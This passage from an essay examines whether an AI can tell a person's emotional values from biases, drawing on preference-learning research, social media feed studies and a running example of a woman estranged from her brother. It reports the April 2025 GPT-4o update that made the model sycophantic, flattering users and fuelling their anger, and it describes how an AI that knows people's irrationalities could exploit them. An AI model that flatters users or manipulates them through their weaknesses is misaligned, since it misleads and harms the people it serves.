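The result also depends on how often she is angry. If she is calm for three quarters of her choices, she refuses about 31% of the letters, and the formula implies that replying is better by 0.8 units. If she is angry for three quarters of them, it implies that refusing is better by 0.8 units. The assistant would treat this number as a measure of how much she wants her brother back, although it mostly reflects how often she is angry.

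### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is quite general. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An AI observes only the behaviour. They showed that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

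The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces the behaviour we observed. For example, an AI could suppose that Ana wants only to collect stamps, but is so bad at pursuing this goal that she quarrels with her brother instead. Further observation would not rule this out, because the proof assumes that the AI can already predict her behaviour perfectly.

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. A complete explanation of Ana has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than that program. One is that she wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and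 always wants to do exactly what she is doing.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In Ana's case, it would have to specify how much her anger distorts her view of the money and how much it distorts her view of the secrecy.

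An AI also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose one explanation of Ana's behaviour is that she wants peace and pursues it fairly well. Another is that she wants conflict and does nearly the reverse of what would achieve it. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged and adds very little to the program.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it well, pointing out that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational and that one person may give different answers at different times. Any particular way of dividing Ana's behaviour into values and errors therefore seems to contain information that is not in the behaviour itself. They compare their result to Hume's argument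 that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

They conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when a friend is not thinking straight. Armstrong (2019) suggests in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that the shared assumptions come from empathy. We predict other people by using our own minds as a model, so it seems obvious to us that Ana is not trying and failing to collect stamps. This would not be obvious to an AI without empathy. Armstrong thinks such an AI could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational. In his view, this conclusion would not be false, because ascribing preferences to someone is an interpretation of them.

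A language model is better placed to tell the difference than an AI that only watches Ana open her post. It has learned from a huge number of remarks people have made about each other's tempers, such as "she was upset and didn't mean it", so it can pick up many shared assumptions without anyone having to program them. But Ana's friends might disagree about whether her anger is misleading her, and a model that learned from all of them would learn their disagreement. It could also learn prejudices, such as taking women's anger less seriously than men's.

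### Looking at how someone decides

Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest that an AI could learn more by examining how a person reaches a decision. They imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. These goals are exact opposites here, but either can lead her to call. If she called because her cards gave her a good chance of winning, she probably wants the money. If she called because Bob's confident manner made her expect to lose, she probably wants to flatter him.

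Likewise, it would help to know what Ana is thinking about when she refuses a letter. If she is thinking about the months her brother spent concealing the sale, her anger is integral to the decision and may express something she values. If she is thinking about a humiliating meeting at work, we have good reason to discount her anger. This still assumes that a person's values show up in the considerations that move them. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that we would need to know what the parts of a decision process mean. That is easy when a programmer has labelled one of them "cards", but much harder in a brain.

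### What counts as a bias?

A value is hard to tell from a bias even in everyday cases. The Future of Life Institute gives an example from the AI researcher Owain Evans, in which you promise to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. You may have given in to temptation, or you may value living for the moment.

In *What are biases, anyway?*, Armstrong argues that the word "bias" covers several different things. His six examples might apply to Ana as follows.

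| Kind of bias | What it involves | How it might affect Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | Working out only some of the consequences | She does not think about who would come to her wedding |
| Prejudice | An instinctive reaction the person would rather not have | She distrusts her brother's motives because he works in finance |
| Akrasia, or weakness of will | Giving short-term desires extra weight | The relief of tearing up a letter outweighs her wish for peace |
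| Endorsed preference | A desire she approves of that conflicts with her others | Her loyalty to her brother conflicts with her insistence on honesty |
| Priming | Making some considerations more noticeable | A picture of the house on the envelope reminds her of the sale |
| Feedback loop | A system's recommendations changing what she wants | An app shows her more and more stories about cutting off relatives |

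An AI therefore can't find biases by looking for one kind of thing in the mind. A prejudice has the same form as a preference, and differs mainly in that the person wants to be rid of it. Even a desire that Ana approves of can count as a bias if the AI has to sacrifice it to make her preferences consistent. Armstrong also warns of circularity. Many theories define idealized preferences as what remains once we remove a person's biases, so they can't also define a bias as a departure from those preferences.

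In Armstrong's own plan, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) describes, designers would supply the assumptions and a procedure for combining a person's partial preferences into a single utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. The AI would do most of the inferring. This plan makes the assumptions explicit, but somebody still has to decide whether to include Ana's anger as a preference or remove it as an error.

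### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether an AI could learn people's biases instead of having programmers specify them. Their simulated people moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares contained rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others planned only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping into a bad square. Each type also had a version that sometimes acted at random.

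One method learned how these people planned using 7,000 tasks in which their goals were given, then inferred their goals in 1,000 others. A second method was given no goals and instead started from the assumption that the people were close to rational. The researchers scored each method by how much reward an AI would earn by pursuing the goals the method inferred.

The first method earned about 90% of the maximum on average and the second about 86%. With the same kind of neural network, assuming that everyone was perfectly rational earned 67%, and assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 80%. Learning the biases therefore worked better than making a wrong assumption about them. But the neural network could only approximate planning, which lowered its scores. For people with no bias, a method with an exact planner earned 98%, compared with about 86% to 87% for the two learning methods. The exact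 planner also did better than the learning methods for every biased person who did not act randomly, even though it ignored their biases.

In one version of the experiment, the second method did not start by assuming that people were close to rational, and it earned less than 3%. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since the method had little left to separate goals from mistakes.

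None of the simulated people had moods, and neither method's assumptions would be a safe guide to Ana's moods. To use the first method, designers would need cases in which they already knew whether she should reply to her brother. The second method would tend to favour the explanation that her values change, because that explanation attributes no mistakes to her. Assuming that people are mostly rational therefore leads a method to count emotions as values whenever possible.

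*Human irrationality* (2021) later found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. It describes a person who can risk falling into a hole to reach one of two prizes. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize they prefer, so we learn nothing about what they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize they prefer. Similarly, suppose Ana politely answers every letter when she is calm, but when she is angry she refuses to answer the ones that mention the house, and only those. The assistant can learn from her anger what she minds, but only if it already has a reasonably accurate model of how anger affects her.

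But such a model would also be useful for manipulating her. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarizes work with Rebecca Gorman on a simulated recommendation system. They concluded that an AI that knows people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that knows their values, because it can exploit an irrationality without giving the person anything they want. For example, a shop's assistant that knew Ana spends more after a quarrel could bring up her brother just before a sale. Armstrong therefore recommends teaching AI systems people's preferences directly, labelled as preferences. This is sensible when we know which label to use, but in Ana's case we are still trying to find that out.

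### What social media feeds learn from anger

Recommendation algorithms have had this problem for years. Many social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply, share or linger, and treat engagement as evidence of what the user wants to see. If people reply to posts because the posts infuriate them, the algorithm will show them more infuriating posts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read these in random order and said what emotions each author expressed, how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like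 it.

The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety and sadness, by a little over 0.2. The political tweets were also more hostile to the other side, by 0.24, and reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier, since platforms want users to return. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger, anxiety and sadness.

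Users valued the political tweets in the algorithmic feed 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. This is good evidence that people don't engage with angry political tweets simply because they prefer them. But their stated preferences may still have been biased. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets that users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility but may have shown people more opinions they already held. A user might also ask not to see reports of a real injustice because they are upsetting, but that wouldn't be evidence that anger about the injustice is mistaken.

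Northwestern University (2026) describes a more recent experiment that compared engagement ranking and a chronological feed with an algorithm that showed fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from people who post constantly. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The new algorithm reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. Its designers changed how often extreme posts appeared, so they did not have to decide which users' anger was justified. They still had to decide what counted as toxic, and a furious post about an eviction might qualify.

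Feeds can also change the emotions they learn from. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment in which Facebook changed the emotions in 689,003 users' own posts by altering what they saw. If an app made Ana angry for three quarters of her choices instead of one quarter, its estimate would change from 0.8 units in favour of replying to 0.8 units in favour of refusing. The app would seem to be learning her preferences more accurately as it provoked her, although what she chose when calm and what she chose when angry had not changed.

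### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Chatbots can learn from momentary approval too. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began to withdraw the update within days. The model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

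The update made several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its tests before release had looked good, and users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

Suppose Ana had told this model, an hour after learning about the sale, that she was going to cut her brother off. If it had called her decision brave, she might well have given it a thumbs-up. That rating would have measured how she felt about the answer that night, not what she thought a week later. We can't tell from this case how much of the problem came from emotional ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and calm people enjoy flattery too. But it does show that a developer can train a model on what people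 approve of in the moment and end up with one that the developer itself considers bad for them.

### Preferences as evidence

Several recent proposals would stop treating preferences as the goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes defining human values in terms of preferences, a practice it traces to theories of rational choice. The alternative is to treat preferences as evidence of values. Ana's refusal of a letter would then suggest that something matters to her, perhaps honesty or her home, and an assistant could respect that value without helping her refuse every letter.

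This proposal gives emotions a more useful role than the standard formula, because an assistant could do more than follow Ana's anger or treat it as noise. But it is a philosophical argument that hasn't been tested as a method. Evidence also needs interpretation. We have to assume that Ana's anger responds to dishonesty before we can treat her refusals as evidence that she values honesty.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how 94 papers on value alignment use the word "values". Of these papers, 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 53% treated values as unchanging. The reliance on preferences is not surprising, because the search started from four influential papers on language models and learning from human feedback. Some of the categories were also hard to apply. Two readers of the same paper agreed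 only about half the time on whether it treated values as unchanging.

Smart and colleagues favour *thick* descriptions of values, which include the social setting that gives an action its meaning. Only 3% of the papers had them. A thin description of Ana's choice is that she prefers refusing to replying by 2 units. A thick one includes her belief that her brother betrayed her, her family's practice of deciding together what happens to their parents' things, and the fact that she would welcome an apology. An assistant with the thick description could see that a letter containing an apology differs from one asking her to sign a form.

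Thick descriptions include what an emotion is about, which makes it easier to ask whether the emotion is fitting. But they don't settle whose description is right. Her brother, for example, might describe the sale as sparing her a burden. Thick descriptions are also hard to build into a system. A proposal called *full-stack alignment* would use thick accounts of norms, roles and obligations, but Kanwal and Tran object that it lacks mechanisms for training or controlling an AI.

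### Emotions as signals of values

A more direct approach starts from the emotions themselves. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) suggested that human values may be grounded in emotional systems people share with other mammals, including play, grief, fear, rage and care. They proposed that human social life builds on these systems, and that thousands of years of culture and deliberation add further values. An AI that started with this account of human values might need fewer examples to learn what a particular person cares about.

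Such an AI would expect Ana to grieve for her mother and care about her brother, so it would be unlikely to treat either feeling as a random mistake. But the list also includes rage, and we can't tell from anger's origin in an ancient emotional system whether Ana's anger about this sale is a good guide to what she values. Sarma and colleagues did not test their proposal on people. They thought the most urgent task was to repeat the psychological studies it would rely on, because so many findings in the field had failed to replicate. The failures of the disgust experiments suggest that this concern was justified.

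### Talking before rating

One of the few remedies tested in experiments is to have people reflect before an AI learns from their judgments. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system in which a language model discusses a person's judgments with them. The person looks at examples of an AI's behaviour and explains what is good or bad about each. The language model guesses which features the person is responding to and suggests others they might consider. After the person replies, the system asks about a case it rates as especially uncertain. A language model then uses the whole conversation to predict the person's judgments of new cases.

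In the first study, 21 people judged whether a simulated apple-picker was behaving respectfully towards others. The system predicted their judgments with 68% accuracy (adjusted because one answer was much more common than the other), compared with 59% for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident, and accuracy rose from 53% without the dialogue to 65% with it. These results are encouraging, but the studies were small, and in the second, a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's judgments, without any dialogue, reached 79%. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree a lot and there are few examples to learn from.

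After the conversation, the participants made the judgments that the system had to predict, and several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the system influencing the judgments it then predicted. This isn't necessarily a fault, since reflection is supposed to change people's minds, but it makes accuracy a poor measure of whether the change was for the better.

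Blair and colleagues did not measure emotions, so their studies don't show whether dialogue helps people separate an emotional value from a bias, though it might. To test what Ana's anger responds to, a system could ask whether she would still refuse her brother's letters if he had told her about the sale in advance. But if it asked her on the night she found out, she might come up with better reasons for being furious. One participant in the second study relied on "vibes" for some of the harder cases, and a system that rewards articulate reasons may give too little weight to feelings that people can't yet explain.

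### When preferences change

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems inevitably help form people's preferences, so treating preferences as fixed is a mistake. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, longer-lasting commitments to being a certain sort of person, and abstract values. They note that hunger, arousal and scarcity can change what people want from moment to moment. Ana's wish to tear up a letter would be a short-term want, while being a loyal sister might be one of her lasting commitments.

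They propose limits on how an AI may influence these layers, one of which concerns *inner coherence*. The system would estimate how much a person's layers of preference conflict at each moment, add up these estimates over time, and keep the total below a set level. An app that kept provoking Ana to act against her loyalty to her brother would break this rule. But the system could also reduce the conflict by gradually persuading her that loyalty doesn't matter, or by discouraging an anger she has good reason to feel.

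A second limit, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person not strongly prefer, at the end of the period, that things had gone differently. This would count against an assistant that helped Ana send a cruel letter she later regretted. However, her approval after her preferences change is a weak justification, as it was for Yudkowsky's AI, because the assistant may have helped cause the change. Kanwal and Tran want further limits on manipulation for this reason. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that doesn't specify how to measure conflict between someone's values or how much regret is too much.

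They build on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who include a person's changing preferences in the mathematical model of the situation an AI acts in. Kanwal and Tran say that existing methods implicitly favour a person's preferences at different moments. Engagement ranking favours what people want right now, while training on human feedback favours how they judge an interaction afterwards. People aren't necessarily calm at either moment, and Ana may rate a conversation while she is still crying.

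Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. The rule would forbid Ana's assistant to reply to the letters on her behalf, because her angry self would object, and forbid it to send them back, because her calm self would. The assistant could keep the letters in a drawer and tell her where they are. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing. Doing nothing is acceptable while Ana has time to decide, and the assistant doesn't need to know whether her anger is a value or a bias. But if her brother wrote that he was dying, she could lose the chance to reply while the letter sat in the drawer, and the assistant would have to rely on one of the three explanations.
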